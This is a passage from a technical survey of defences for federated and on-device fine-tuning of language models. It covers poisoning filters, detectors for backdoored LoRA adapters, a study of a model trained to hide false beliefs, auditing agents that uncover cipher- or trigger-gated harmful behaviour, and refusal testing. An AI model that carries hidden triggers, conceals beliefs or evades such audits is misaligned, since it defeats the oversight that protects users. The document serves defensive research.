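With Llama, the first two poisoners reduced safety by 55 points, and the next three reduced it by only 13 more. A filter that catches half the poisoners may therefore restore much less than half of the lost safety.

The filter is a linear probe, the same kind of simple classifier that Cao and colleagues used, but it reads changes in weights instead of a model's internal activity. Before federated training begins, the server simulates participants with harmless and harmful data and records how their adapters change. It takes the changes in the B matrices of the model's first layer, strings them together into one long vector and scales that vector to length one, which discards the size of the change and keeps its direction. It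 then fits a score between 0 and 1:

s = σ(a · x + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the scaled vector, and a and c are what the probe learns. During federated training, the server turns the scores for participant i into a trust factor wᵢ, also between 0 and 1, and uses it in the merge:

W ← W + Σᵢ (nᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼwⱼ) · ΔWᵢ

In the earlier example with three phones, the updates were +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05, from 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their weighted average was +0.01. If the server gives phone B a trust score of 0.1 and the others a score of 1, B counts as 30 examples instead of 300, and the average becomes +0.05. When the average trust score in a round falls below 0.2, the server discards the round.

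The system comes in three versions. The step-level version scores the adapter after every local training step, and the client-level version scores only the finished update. In the shadow version, each participant trains a second adapter that the server inspects but never merges. With three poisoners and Llama, the share of safe answers rose from 14.8% to 76.4% with the step-level version, 66.0% with the client-level version and 77.1% with the shadow version, while the best of seven older methods reached 20.6%. On Qwen, the shadow version reached 96.9%, but the step-level version reached only 58.5% and the client-level version 56.7%. Both did worse than DnC, an older filter that reached 67.1% here but had failed in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

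The shadow version has the best results but the weakest security. Nothing ties the shadow adapter to the update that the server merges, so the check is only as trustworthy as the software on the participant's machine. The shadow version also doubled training memory, from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, which would be a serious obstacle on a phone.

False alarms would also matter more in a large fleet. In the Llama test above, with two poisoners among ten participants, the client-level version flagged every poisoned update but also 13% of the honest ones. If five of the 5,000 phones in a round were hostile, the same error rates would flag those five and about 650 honest phones. The 13% is uncertain because it comes from only eight honest participants.

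*Safe-FedLLM* also assumes that every participant's adapter starts from the same random values as the adapters that trained the probe. An operator can arrange this if it controls the training program. A probe trained for one model may fail on another, and its accuracy declines as the shared model changes over the rounds. The step-level and client-level versions therefore stop revising their trust factors after round 20, so a participant that turned hostile in round 21 would keep its good rating. Both versions also build up a history for each participant, which suits a group of hospitals but not anonymous phones that may take part only once.

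### Why the poisoned updates looked normal before

Both results can be right, because Ye and colleagues compared whole updates by how closely their directions matched, while *Safe-FedLLM* learns from labelled examples which differences matter.

Suppose an update has 1,000 weights, each varying randomly between participants with a standard deviation of 1, and poisoning shifts one particular weight by 6. Two honest updates typically lie √2000 ≈ 44.7 apart, while an honest and a poisoned one lie √2036 ≈ 45.1 apart. That difference is too small for a filter that compares distances to detect reliably, but a probe trained to read the shifted weight would separate the two groups by six standard deviations.

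The experiments also differed in the base model, the rank of the adapters (32 against 8) and the part of the update examined, so labels may not be the only reason the results differed. The probe had an easier task in one respect, because its training and test examples, though different, came from the same collections of harmless and harmful text. Its success shows that a server can detect a kind of poison the probe was trained on. It is unknown whether the probe would detect planted bias or harmful text from an unfamiliar source.

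In *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an outside organisation with a clean dataset trains its own reference update in each round and scores every device's update against it, using only the weights that matter most. This method needs no examples of poisoning, but it does need clean data that resembles the data on people's devices, which is hard to get when that data is private messages. The organisation also has to read each device's update.

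### Reading a finished adapter

Other detectors examine an adapter after training. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) presents one designed for public collections of adapters, where a user can download the weights but knows nothing about the training data or any trigger.

The detector looks at four matrices in one layer of the model: the query, key, value and output projections, which control how the model combines information from different words. For each, it computes the change ΔW = BA. Like any matrix, ΔW is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, written σ₁ for the strongest, σ₂ for the next and so on. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such patterns per matrix. The detector then calculates five statistics:

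- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the overall size of the change, √(Σσⱼ²);
- the concentration, σ₁ / Σσⱼ, which is the strongest pattern's share of the total;
- the entropy, −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ with πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ, which is low when a few patterns dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

A backdoor is often a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so its update may be concentrated in a few patterns. For example, a rank-4 update with singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a concentration (the largest value's share of the total) of 0.40, and the entropy of the shares is 1.28. An update with values of 8.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has the same total, but its concentration is 0.85 and its entropy is 0.59, so it would look more suspicious on both measures.

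Each adapter has a signature of 20 numbers, five statistics for each of four matrices. For each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, researchers fitted a classifier to the signatures of 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier then correctly classified all of the 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters it was tested on.

No single statistic was enough to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones. A common measure of detection is the AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter looks more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the four matrices, kurtosis alone had an AUC of 0.979 for Llama but only 0.831 for Qwen and 0.786 for Gemma.

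In some adapters, the researchers could read the planted response from the weights. They translated the strongest pattern in one Llama matrix into words and looked for the response among the top 20. It ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but it was usually missing from the top 20 when only 1% was.

A perfect score on 50 clean adapters is limited evidence that a detector rarely raises false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean adapters would have an 8% chance of correctly clearing all 50, and it would raise 50,000 false alarms across a million phones with clean adapters. The test adapters also changed only layer 21, while the writing assistant's adapter changes 96 matrices throughout the model.

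*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compared weight-based and behavioural methods for detecting poisoned adapters. The adapters turned a small model into a filter for malicious prompts, and the poisoned ones let through any prompt that contained a trigger. The weight-based detector measured how unevenly the size of an adapter's change was spread across the model's matrices. The behavioural detector put various phrases in front of test prompts and checked which ones changed the model's answers.

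The weight statistic perfectly separated 34 clean and poisoned adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the 7-billion-weight version, its AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random starting values affected the weights more than the poisoning did. Only four of the 23 adapters in that comparison were clean, so the AUC is a rough estimate. The behavioural detector, with its threshold unchanged, worked on the larger model.

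Behavioural detection is weaker when the test phrases don't resemble the trigger. With phrases close to the trigger, the detector was perfect on the small model, and without them it found 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The range of phrases that are similar enough can also be narrower than a tester would expect. An adapter trained with a reference to one internet standard as its trigger reacted to other references in the same series 96% of the time, but to similar-looking references to other standards only 17%.

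The 20-number signature might scale to 7 billion weights better than a single statistic, but neither study tested that. Until someone does, the operator of a larger model has little reason to rely on weights alone.

### New recipes, informed adversaries and unplanned erosion

A backdoor detector can fail when the training recipe changes. Lelle found that a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The writing assistant's operator can avoid this problem because it chooses the rank for all phones and can calibrate the detector on adapters made with the same program. But it cannot control what the owners write. A courier who sends the same five messages all day may produce an unusually concentrated adapter without any backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested clean adapters from four public datasets that were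 also in the calibration data, so their results do not show how often the detector would flag clean adapters trained on unfamiliar data.

The same researchers assume an adversary who does not adapt to the detector, and they leave open how well it would work against one who does. That assumption is weak for personal adapters because they never leave the phone. The detector therefore has to run on the phone, where a determined attacker could extract the detector and study it.

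Safety erosion involves no trigger or planted rule, so there is no obvious reason for it to leave a concentrated pattern, and neither of the two adapter detectors was tested on it. The amount of change is also a poor guide. In the study of Qwen3-8B described earlier, the safety score collapsed only after changes to the weights had slowed. An operator could train a new detector on adapters that have lost refusals and adapters that have not, but would first need behavioural tests to label them.

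### Comparing a model with its base

Another approach compares an adapted model with the model it came from, which requires no labelled examples. The methods below go beyond reading weights because they run both models on ordinary text unrelated to the adaptation. They still don't require the training data or a prior suspicion about what to test.

One method subtracts the base model's average internal activations from the adapted model's and translates the difference into words. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that this becomes less effective when the training data mixes the topic of interest with unrelated text, as a phone's messages would.

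Their own method compares logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_adapted(x) − ℓᵛ_base(x)

Diff Mining compares the token scores of the base and adapted models at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most, then reports the tokens that appear on the most lists. Suppose that after "The weather today is", the score for "discharge" is 2.1 in the base model and 3.4 in the model adapted on a nurse's device. Neither model would suggest the word there, so a behavioural test would not detect the change. But if "discharge" appears on the lists for thousands of positions across unrelated texts, the adapter has probably learned from clinical notes.

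Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens with this method than with activation differences, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as text on the topic. They also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate.

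The researchers knew the 52 beliefs when they made these matches. The list also contained "aluminum", "iron" and "copper", which fit a belief that graders like the atomic number after an element's name. An auditor who didn't know the beliefs would know to ask about chemistry but would still have to discover the rule. The choice of text also affects which words appear. Colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

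The writing assistant's operator could run Diff Mining on every version of the shared model. The method is less suitable for personal adapters, even if a phone had the power to run it, because its list of tokens could include illnesses, names and other private subjects. Sending that list to the operator would reveal much of what on-device training was meant to protect. The list could also miss unsafe changes. The nurse's list might look the same even if the assistant had become willing to write threatening letters, because the method counts only tokens whose scores rise, and ordinary web text rarely calls for a refusal.

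### What an auditor loses without the training data

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied an auditor with much better access. In their setting, a company lets customers fine-tune its model on its own servers, so it holds the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The researchers gave all three to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The agent chose how to investigate, then rated the risk from 0 to 10. It audited eight models with hidden attacks and five harmless ones, 20 times each.

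The table shows how many audits of the attacked models exceeded a threshold that about 1% of audits of harmless models also exceeded.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| All three, plus summaries of the data, tests tailored to it and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

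The dataset is so useful because the agent can work out from it what to ask. Some of the attacked models behaved well on ordinary requests and gave harmful answers only in a cipher or after a trigger. The agent could learn the cipher from the training examples, encode a harmful question and decode the reply. An auditor without the data would have to guess that a cipher existed.

The table does not measure the loss exactly, because the experiment had no run that combined questions with the standard requests but withheld the data. The 1% threshold is also fragile because it depends on a single audit out of 100. In one comparison, giving the agent summaries of the data reduced detection at this threshold from 47.7% to 4.2%, although detection was about equal with and without the summaries at a 5% threshold.

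For the shared model, the writing assistant's operator is in the situation described in the table's first two rows. For a personal adapter, the operator cannot even ask the questions, and the phone, which has both the adapter and the data, is too small to run an agent of this kind.

Some of the agent's false alarms would have been useful to this operator, which wants to know whether an adapter is safe. The agent sometimes gave a high risk rating to the model trained on harmless Alpaca data because that model had lost some of its refusals. Egler and colleagues had to count these ratings as errors, since they were looking for customers with bad intentions.

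### Limits on encrypted updates

Filters such as *Safe-FedLLM* and *FL-OA* inspect each update individually, which secure aggregation prevents. A server could still apply a probe to the sum of the updates, but it couldn't reduce the weight of the participant who caused a problem. A few hospitals might agree to let a coordinator read their individual updates. With phones, the operator could run the filter inside secure hardware or require each phone to prove that its hidden update has a required property.

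*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) showed how such proofs can enforce a limit on the size of each update. Without a limit, one phone's update can outweigh all the others. In the earlier example of secure aggregation, phones A, B and C contributed 10, −30 and 30, for a total of 10. If C sent 30,000 instead, the total would be 29,980, and the server could not tell which phone was responsible.

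In RoFL, a phone replaces each number w in its update with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: the server can't read the number, and the phone can't change it later. The commitment is the pair (gʷhʳ, gʳ), where r is a secret random number, and g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which it is easy to compute powers but infeasible to work backwards to a large exponent. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them:

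gʷ¹hʳ¹ · gʷ²hʳ² = gʷ¹⁺ʷ²hʳ¹⁺ʳ²

The server multiplies the commitments from all the phones. The secure aggregation protocol gives it the sum of the random numbers, which it uses to cancel the part with h, leaving g raised to the total. The total is small enough to find by search.

Each phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden numbers is true and reveals nothing else. The proof can show that every entry of the update u is below a limit, or that the update's overall size, √(Σuⱼ²), is less than a bound B. The server drops any phone whose proof fails. It can set B to 1.5 times the median of the sizes that phones report, since a minority of phones that report false sizes can't move the median very far.

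The server can save work by checking a random sample of entries, which it picks after the phones have committed to their numbers. If 0.5% of the entries break the limit, the chance of missing all of them with m checks is about 0.995ᵐ, so roughly 3,700 checks reduce it to one in 100 million. Sampling works for limits on single entries but not for the limit on the whole update, where one huge entry could make the sum of squares wrap around to a small number.

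A weak computer took about eight minutes to produce proofs for an update with 262,000 weights, and the proofs increased the upload to 51 megabytes, 48 times its normal size. The time and the upload size both grow in proportion to the number of weights. If the writing assistant's phones sent updates with 6.3 million weights, as many as its personal adapter has, each phone would need more than three hours and upload 1.2 gigabytes per round. Sampling reduces the time but not the upload size.

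In tests with small image models, one hostile participant could plant a backdoor in a single round by sending an oversized update, but a suitable limit on update size prevented this. The limit also protected common inputs against a hostile participant that took part in every round. It did not protect rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, because honest participants had few such examples to correct the backdoor. On these inputs, the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds in one model and 500 in another. Lycklama and colleagues consider this attack less practical in a large fleet, since an attacker would need to control over 1% of the devices to be selected often enough, which for the writing assistant would be more than 10,000 phones.

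A size limit also cannot block harmful content in an update of normal size. The poisoners that Ye and colleagues studied followed the ordinary training procedure but used bad data. Updates trained on harmless messages that erode refusals would pass too, as would most of what the nurse's phone learns.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) extended such checks to any rule that the operator can write as a public calculation on the update. *ACORN* (Bell and colleagues, 2022) reduced the amount of data each participant has to send more than thirtyfold compared with earlier work. In principle, a phone could use a proof of this kind to show that its update passes a linear probe, but it would need the probe's weights, which a hostile participant could study.

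### Undetectable backdoors

Inspection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can hide some backdoors from every detector that runs in a feasible amount of time.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that if secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, a trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can trigger. An auditor who can only query the model and doesn't have the key can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from an honest version.

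A stronger result holds even against an auditor who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, which pass the input through many randomly chosen wave functions and train only a final layer. The malicious trainer runs the normal training procedure but rigs the random choices, and the trained model looks the same as an honestly trained one to anyone without the trainer's secret. The proof assumes that a problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard. A similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer relies on a different hardness assumption.

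These theorems do not contradict the perfect scores on poisoned adapters. They show that undetectable backdoors exist for certain models, not that ordinary poisoning produces them. The result about readable weights has not been proved for language models or LoRA adapters, and it requires a trainer who controls the random choices behind the whole model, as a company that supplies the base model does and one phone among thousands does not.

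An operator that buys its base model therefore can't treat a clean inspection as proof that the model has no backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor's effect can sometimes be removed without detecting the backdoor, but their guarantees cover only functions with a simple mathematical structure, which a writing assistant does not have.

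## Testing an adapted model on the device that holds it

Federated evaluation tests a model on the devices that hold the data and returns only measurements. A gate is a rule that uses such a test to accept or reject an adapted model before anyone relies on it. In the writing assistant, a gate could determine each morning whether the adapter trained overnight replaces the previous one.

A test on the device runs the shared model and the adapter together, so unlike inspecting the weights, it covers the exact combination the owner will use. The operator doesn't need the owner's text or the adapter, but it does need a phone that can run the test, a way to score the result and some reason to believe the report.

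### Google's five steps

Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, described how Google measured whether personal training improves a phone keyboard. The keyboard predicted the next word with a network of 1.4 million weights. Each participating phone carried out five steps:

1. It split its stored text by date, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
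2. It measured how often the shared model predicted the next word correctly in the test part.
3. It trained the model on the training part.
4. It measured the adapted model on the same test part.
5. It sent the change in accuracy to the server.

The server turned the changes into histograms. Owners noticed nothing, because the phones did not use the adapted models for typing.

With the best training settings, mean accuracy rose from 0.166 to 0.19, and 47% of users gained at least 0.02. Another setting lowered mean accuracy by 0.019, which Google learned without making anyone's keyboard worse. The paper gives the number of phones that reported as over 300,000 in the text but over 500,000 in the caption of the results table.

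In one comparison, larger training steps produced a lower average gain than smaller steps (0.015 against 0.018), but the histograms showed that 39% of users gained at least 0.02 with larger steps, compared with 29% with smaller ones. The larger steps also produced more big losses. A gate could make the larger steps the better choice, because phones on which the adapted model did worse would keep the shared model.

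Wang and colleagues proposed such a gate but left live use to later work, so they did not report how well it performs. The simplest version accepts an adapter if its accuracy on the test part exceeds the shared model's by some margin. On a single phone, chance can easily produce or hide such a margin. Suppose the test part has 1,000 words, and the adapter corrects 60 of the shared model's errors but gets 36 words wrong that the shared model got right. The gain is 24 words, or 0.024 in accuracy, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(60 + 36) ≈ 10 words. With 200 test words and the same rates, the gain is about 5 words and the typical chance difference is about 4, so the gate's decision would depend partly on luck.

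Sim, Chandorkar and colleagues simulated many rounds of personal training for speech recognition in *Robust Continuous On-Device Personalization for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021). They found that the model could eventually drift a long way if the phone kept the result of every round, and concluded that continuous adaptation needs acceptance criteria.

### When the phone does not know the right answer

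A phone can test a keyboard model by comparing its predictions with the words the owner types. Speech recognition is harder to test because the phone needs a correct transcript to count the errors, and owners rarely write one. Their corrections are a poor substitute because they cover only the errors they noticed and chose to fix.

Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, described Apple's way around this. A separate model estimated the probability c that each word in a transcript was correct. The phone then estimated the error rate of a transcript with n words as

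estimated error (%) = 100 × (1 − (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n) + ρ

where ρ is a fixed correction for words that the recogniser left out, which have no confidence score. If five words have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.92, the average is 0.87 and the estimated error is 13% plus ρ.

Even a well-made central test can differ from what devices encounter. Apple had human transcripts for a central test of 3,654 requests, on which the estimated error was 12.1% and the true error was 12.0%. On recordings that stayed on users' phones, the estimate was 14.4% for 10,000 requests, 13.2% for 100,000 and 13.1% for 300,000. The estimate took about 100,000 requests to settle because confidence scores are noisy. Paulik and colleagues traced the remaining difference of about one point to recordings that contained only background noise, which had been removed from the central test but not from the phones'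 data.

Apple also chose confidence signals that the personal vocabulary on each phone would hardly affect, such as how well the sound matched the word. Otherwise, personalisation could have raised the confidence scores without improving the transcripts. The phones were not a random sample, since each took part only if its owner had opted in and it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network.

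A more recent method, *FedRAPP* (2026), keeps measurement and adaptation less separate. Each participant adapts a model of images and text to unlabelled images and reports the model's average entropy on those same images before and after. Entropy is high when a model spreads its predictions over many answers. With two possible answers, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%. A drop in entropy means the model has become more confident, but a model can also become more confident in wrong answers.

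### Thirteen simulated medical sites

Gates can also fail when the answers are available and every decision is correct. Xu and Leung (2026) show this in *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?* with a benchmark that simulates 13 medical sites training models to predict patient outcomes. In each round, a site can mix parts of the other sites' models into its own. Each model has six parts and each site can draw on the 12 others, so the sites face 13 × 12 × 6 = 936 such decisions per round.

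The data is semi-synthetic. Patient records come from two public collections of artificial records, about 60,000 Canadian and 974 American, and the researchers use their own formula to draw each patient's outcome. They therefore know the true probability of every outcome and can calculate exactly whether a transfer helps or harms. Seven sites represent a Canadian majority, three a Canadian minority and three the United States. In the two smaller groups, one set of variables has the opposite effect on outcomes from the one it has in the majority, and each of their sites has only 30 patients to train on. These sites have the most to gain from the others' models, but some of what they receive is wrong for their patients.

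The gate estimates the benefit of each transfer on the site's own patients. It admits the transfer if the confidence interval lies above zero, rejects it if the interval lies below zero, and otherwise abstains. The benchmark compares two versions of this gate. One measures the benefit to a saved model, frozen after the site's first 20 rounds of training alone, and the other measures the benefit to the site's current model. The table shows what each version admitted in runs of 600 rounds, averaged over 20 runs.

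| Transfers admitted | Gate using the saved model | Gate using the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to the saved model | 77% | 36% |
| Harmful to the saved model | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Useful to the current model | 61% | 55% |
| Harmful to the current model | 28.7% | 2.2% |

The gate that used the saved model almost never admitted a transfer that would have harmed that model. But the site's model had since changed, and the gate admitted 29% of the transfers that harmed the current model.

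A model with a single weight θ shows how this happens. Its loss is ½(θ − w)², where w = 1 is the best value for the site. The site starts at θ = 0, with a loss of 0.5. Another site's weight is u = 2.5, and each transfer moves θ halfway towards u.

- The first transfer moves the weight to 1.25. The loss falls to 0.031, a benefit of 0.469.
- The second moves it to 1.875, and the loss rises by 0.352 to 0.383.
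- Further transfers bring the weight ever closer to 2.5, where the loss is 1.125, more than twice the loss at the start.

The gate that uses the saved model calculates the same benefit every time, 0.469 for moving halfway from 0 to 2.5. The calculation is correct and every transfer passes, but the site ends up with a worse model than it had before. This happens because the gate tests each step from the old starting point instead of testing the model that the steps have produced.

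With the current model, the gate may also stop admitting a good source, because the evidence in the source's favour shrinks as the site absorbs what it can offer. If the other site's weight is exactly right, at u = 1, the first transfer has a benefit of 0.375, the second 0.094 and the third 0.023.

Xu and Leung also ran the comparison with adapters for Qwen3-1.7B, a language model. After 100 rounds, the gate that used the saved model admitted 60% of the transfers that harmed the current model, and the gate that used the current model admitted 43%. These figures cover 60 selected decisions in each of five runs, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those in the table. They do suggest that the 2% from the simpler models would poorly predict the rate for language models.

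The gate was more successful against deliberate sabotage. When five of the 13 sites sent harmful updates, ordinary federated averaging made every group's model useless. With the gate, the gains hardly changed. Only one of the 13 other methods also let every honest group do better on average than it would have by training alone.

### Auditing the final model

Since neither gate was reliable throughout, Xu and Leung added an audit at the end. Each site compares its final model with one that it trained alone, using patients who played no part in training or in the gate's decisions. Each observation gives a benefit between −1 and 1. Let b be the average benefit over m observations and μ the true average. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that they are further apart than r:

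Pr(|b − μ| > r) ≤ 2e^(−mr²/2)

With M models to audit, the chance that any of the M averages is off by more than r is at most M times as large. Setting this to a tolerated error probability η and solving for r gives the radius in the theorem:

r = √((2/m) · log(2M/η))

The logarithm is natural. With probability at least 1 − η, every measured benefit is within r of the true one. A site uses the shared result only if b − r is above zero and otherwise keeps the model it trained alone. The guarantee holds however many bad decisions came before, because the audit uses fresh data and a model that no longer changes.

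For M = 13 sites and η = 0.05, log(2M/η) = log 520 ≈ 6.25. The table shows the resulting radius and how many models passed the audit, first for the gate that used the saved model and then for the other gate.

| Observations per model | Radius r | Models deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.16 | Almost none |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 65% and 72% |
| 20,000 | 0.025 | 92% and 95% |

The deployment figures come from the empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter than r because it accounts for how much the observations vary. In a related check with 5,000 observations, the simple radius identified 197 of the 1,851 harmful transfers that the saved-model gate was still admitting in the last round, and the tighter bound identified 691.

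None of the deployed models had a negative true benefit. With 5,000 observations, the audited sites kept 98% of the gain in accuracy. Most of the rejected models belonged to majority sites, which had little to gain. The guarantee does not cover the separate test patients, but on them the number of honest sites that did worse than they would have alone fell from 37 of 260 to 12 for the first gate and from 24 to 12 for the second.

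The benchmark generates outcomes from a formula, so it can draw 5,000 observations for a site with 30 training patients. A real hospital would struggle to supply that many. The results also come from one simulated federation with one kind of attack, and Xu and Leung do not extend the guarantee to real patients.

For the writing assistant, applying the theorem to one million adapters at once instead of 13 models raises the logarithm only from 6.25 to 17.5, so a radius of 0.05 needs about 14,000 observations per phone instead of 5,000. But if each message counts as one observation and an owner writes 50 a day, collecting them takes 280 days, during which the phone can't train on any of those messages. An adapter that changes every night would have been replaced long before then. One phone's data can't support a guarantee of this kind unless the benefit is large.

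### Better suggestions, fewer refusals

All of these gates measure how well a model fits local data. The nurse's adapter would pass Google's test easily, since it predicts clinical phrases much better than the shared model. An audit with 20,000 of the nurse's messages would show the same thing with more certainty. Neither test would include a request for a threatening letter, because the nurse never asks for one.

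Experiments by Guo and colleagues showed that testing general ability adds little protection. In *FedDetox*, ten simulated participants trained Qwen2.5-1.5B together on 16,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. The share of harmful requests that the model answered in AdvBench, a standard test set, rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. Its score on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 59.6% to 57.9%, so a check that allowed a two-point drop would have accepted the model.

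Some researchers measure drift from the original model instead. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three models of roughly a billion weights on three tasks in turn. After each task, they compared the adapted model with the original on a fixed set of reference prompts that they never used for training. For a prompt x, the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions of the next token:

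D(x) = Σᵥ p_adapted(v | x) · log(p_adapted(v | x) / p_base(v | x))

If the base model gives a 90% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins a threatening letter, and the adapted model gives 50% to each, the drift is 0.51. The drift is zero if the two models' predictions are the same. A phone that stores its adapter separately can calculate the drift without anyone grading an answer, by running the prompt once with the adapter and once without.

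After the first task, accuracy on that task had risen by 0.28 to 0.33 in all three models, so a gate based on usefulness would have passed them all. But average drift was already 3.0 in Gemma, compared with 0.5 in Qwen and Llama. After all three tasks, Gemma's average accuracy across them was 0.32, compared with 0.59 for Qwen and 0.49 for Llama.

Drift was a less dependable warning when the researchers reversed the order of the tasks. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the reverse order. Paula and colleagues conclude that drift needs more validation before anyone uses it to set thresholds. Drift also measures change of any kind, so the clinical language that the nurse wants would raise it too, unless the reference prompts are requests where any change would be unwelcome.

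### Filtering the text before training

*FedDetox* checks the training data rather than the trained model. The operator trains a classifier with 25 million weights to imitate Llama Guard 3-8B, a much larger model that detects unsafe text, and sends the classifier to every participant. Before training, each device uses the classifier to check its own prompts. If the classifier flags a prompt as unsafe, the device keeps the prompt but trains the model to prefer a standard refusal over the original answer.

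With the filter, the model answered 14.0% of harmful AdvBench requests, close to the original 10.8%. Only discarding the flagged examples left the share at 25.6%, so most of the improvement came from the added refusals. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 46.9% to 33.9% without the filter and recovered only to 38.9% with it.

A phone could run the same filter before training a personal adapter, but the adapted model would still need testing because the filter would let through harmless text that weakens refusals. False alarms are a bigger problem than they would be if the phone discarded flagged prompts, because it instead trains the model to refuse them. If the classifier mistook the nurse's notes about overdoses for dangerous requests, the assistant would learn to refuse to help with notes the nurse needs to write.

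### Sending safety prompts to the phone

To test safety, the operator has to supply a mix of requests that the assistant should decline and harmless ones that look similar, as in the example of the nurse's phone. The phone answers them with its adapter switched on and reports how many it declined in each group. The phone has the local outputs, which Oh and Bui noted the server lacks.

Testing with prompts for which the operator has decided the right responses in advance avoids much of Apple's difficulty with missing answers and requires none of the owner's data. The prompts must include harmless requests, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. Running the same prompts with the adapter switched off shows which failures the adapter caused and which were already in the shared model.

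At 20 tokens a second, a phone can generate 300 answers of 100 tokens each in 25 minutes, and it can do this while it charges. A shorter test may work almost as well if the operator chooses the prompts carefully. For speech models, *ValSub* (2025) selects a small set of recordings that measures forgetting about as well as a large set, without using any data from users. An operator could select safety prompts in a similar way by trying a large collection on adapters that it has deliberately weakened on its own servers.

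### Who grades the answers

A person or a program still has to decide whether each answer was a refusal. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that". *CSULoRA* (2026), which presents a method for repairing adapters after training, used such a search in its tests and acknowledges that this cannot show how harmful an answer is. The search could count an answer as a refusal even if the assistant apologised and then wrote a threatening letter.

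A small classifier on the device can check the whole answer. In *FedMentor* (2025), which trains language models on mental health data, an automatic toxicity detector scores each participant's answers, and the system reports the share below a fixed threshold as the "safe rate". However, toxicity is not the same as harm, since a letter can threaten someone with the line "I know which school your children go to" without using an offensive word.

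Using the adapted model as its own judge would be a mistake, because the training that weakened its refusals may also have weakened its judgement. Safety probes can also become less reliable as the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested probes that stayed unchanged while adapters changed the model around them. Training on safety data harmed the probes' performance more than the same amount of training on general data, and pushed false alarms further above the intended rate. Each result comes from a single training run. Still, the findings make Cao and colleagues' experiments less encouraging, because a probe's old threshold may no longer work even if the probe still ranks requests correctly.

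The device could send the answers to the operator's servers for a stronger model to grade. The answers might contain private information even though the prompts don't, because the adapter learned from private text. For example, the adapted model might use the real neighbour's name when prompted to write a threatening letter to a neighbour.

The most practical grader is probably the shared model on the same phone with the adapter switched off. Local training doesn't change it, and the operator can measure its grading errors before release. If it recognises only 80% of harmful answers, the operator can allow for that when interpreting the results.

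### What a clean result proves

Suppose an adapter declines all 300 harmful requests. If its true failure rate on such requests is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is about

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 prompts without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. With a grader that misses a fifth of harmful answers, the limit rises to 1.25%.

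*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to published safety tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, which is more than any of the eight test sets in the paper contains. Much lower rates can matter in a large fleet. According to *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), a well-trained model may give an unsafe answer to a prompt only once in a million attempts. If that were the rate for every request and each of the million phones handled ten requests a day, the writing assistant would give an average of ten unsafe answers a day across the fleet.

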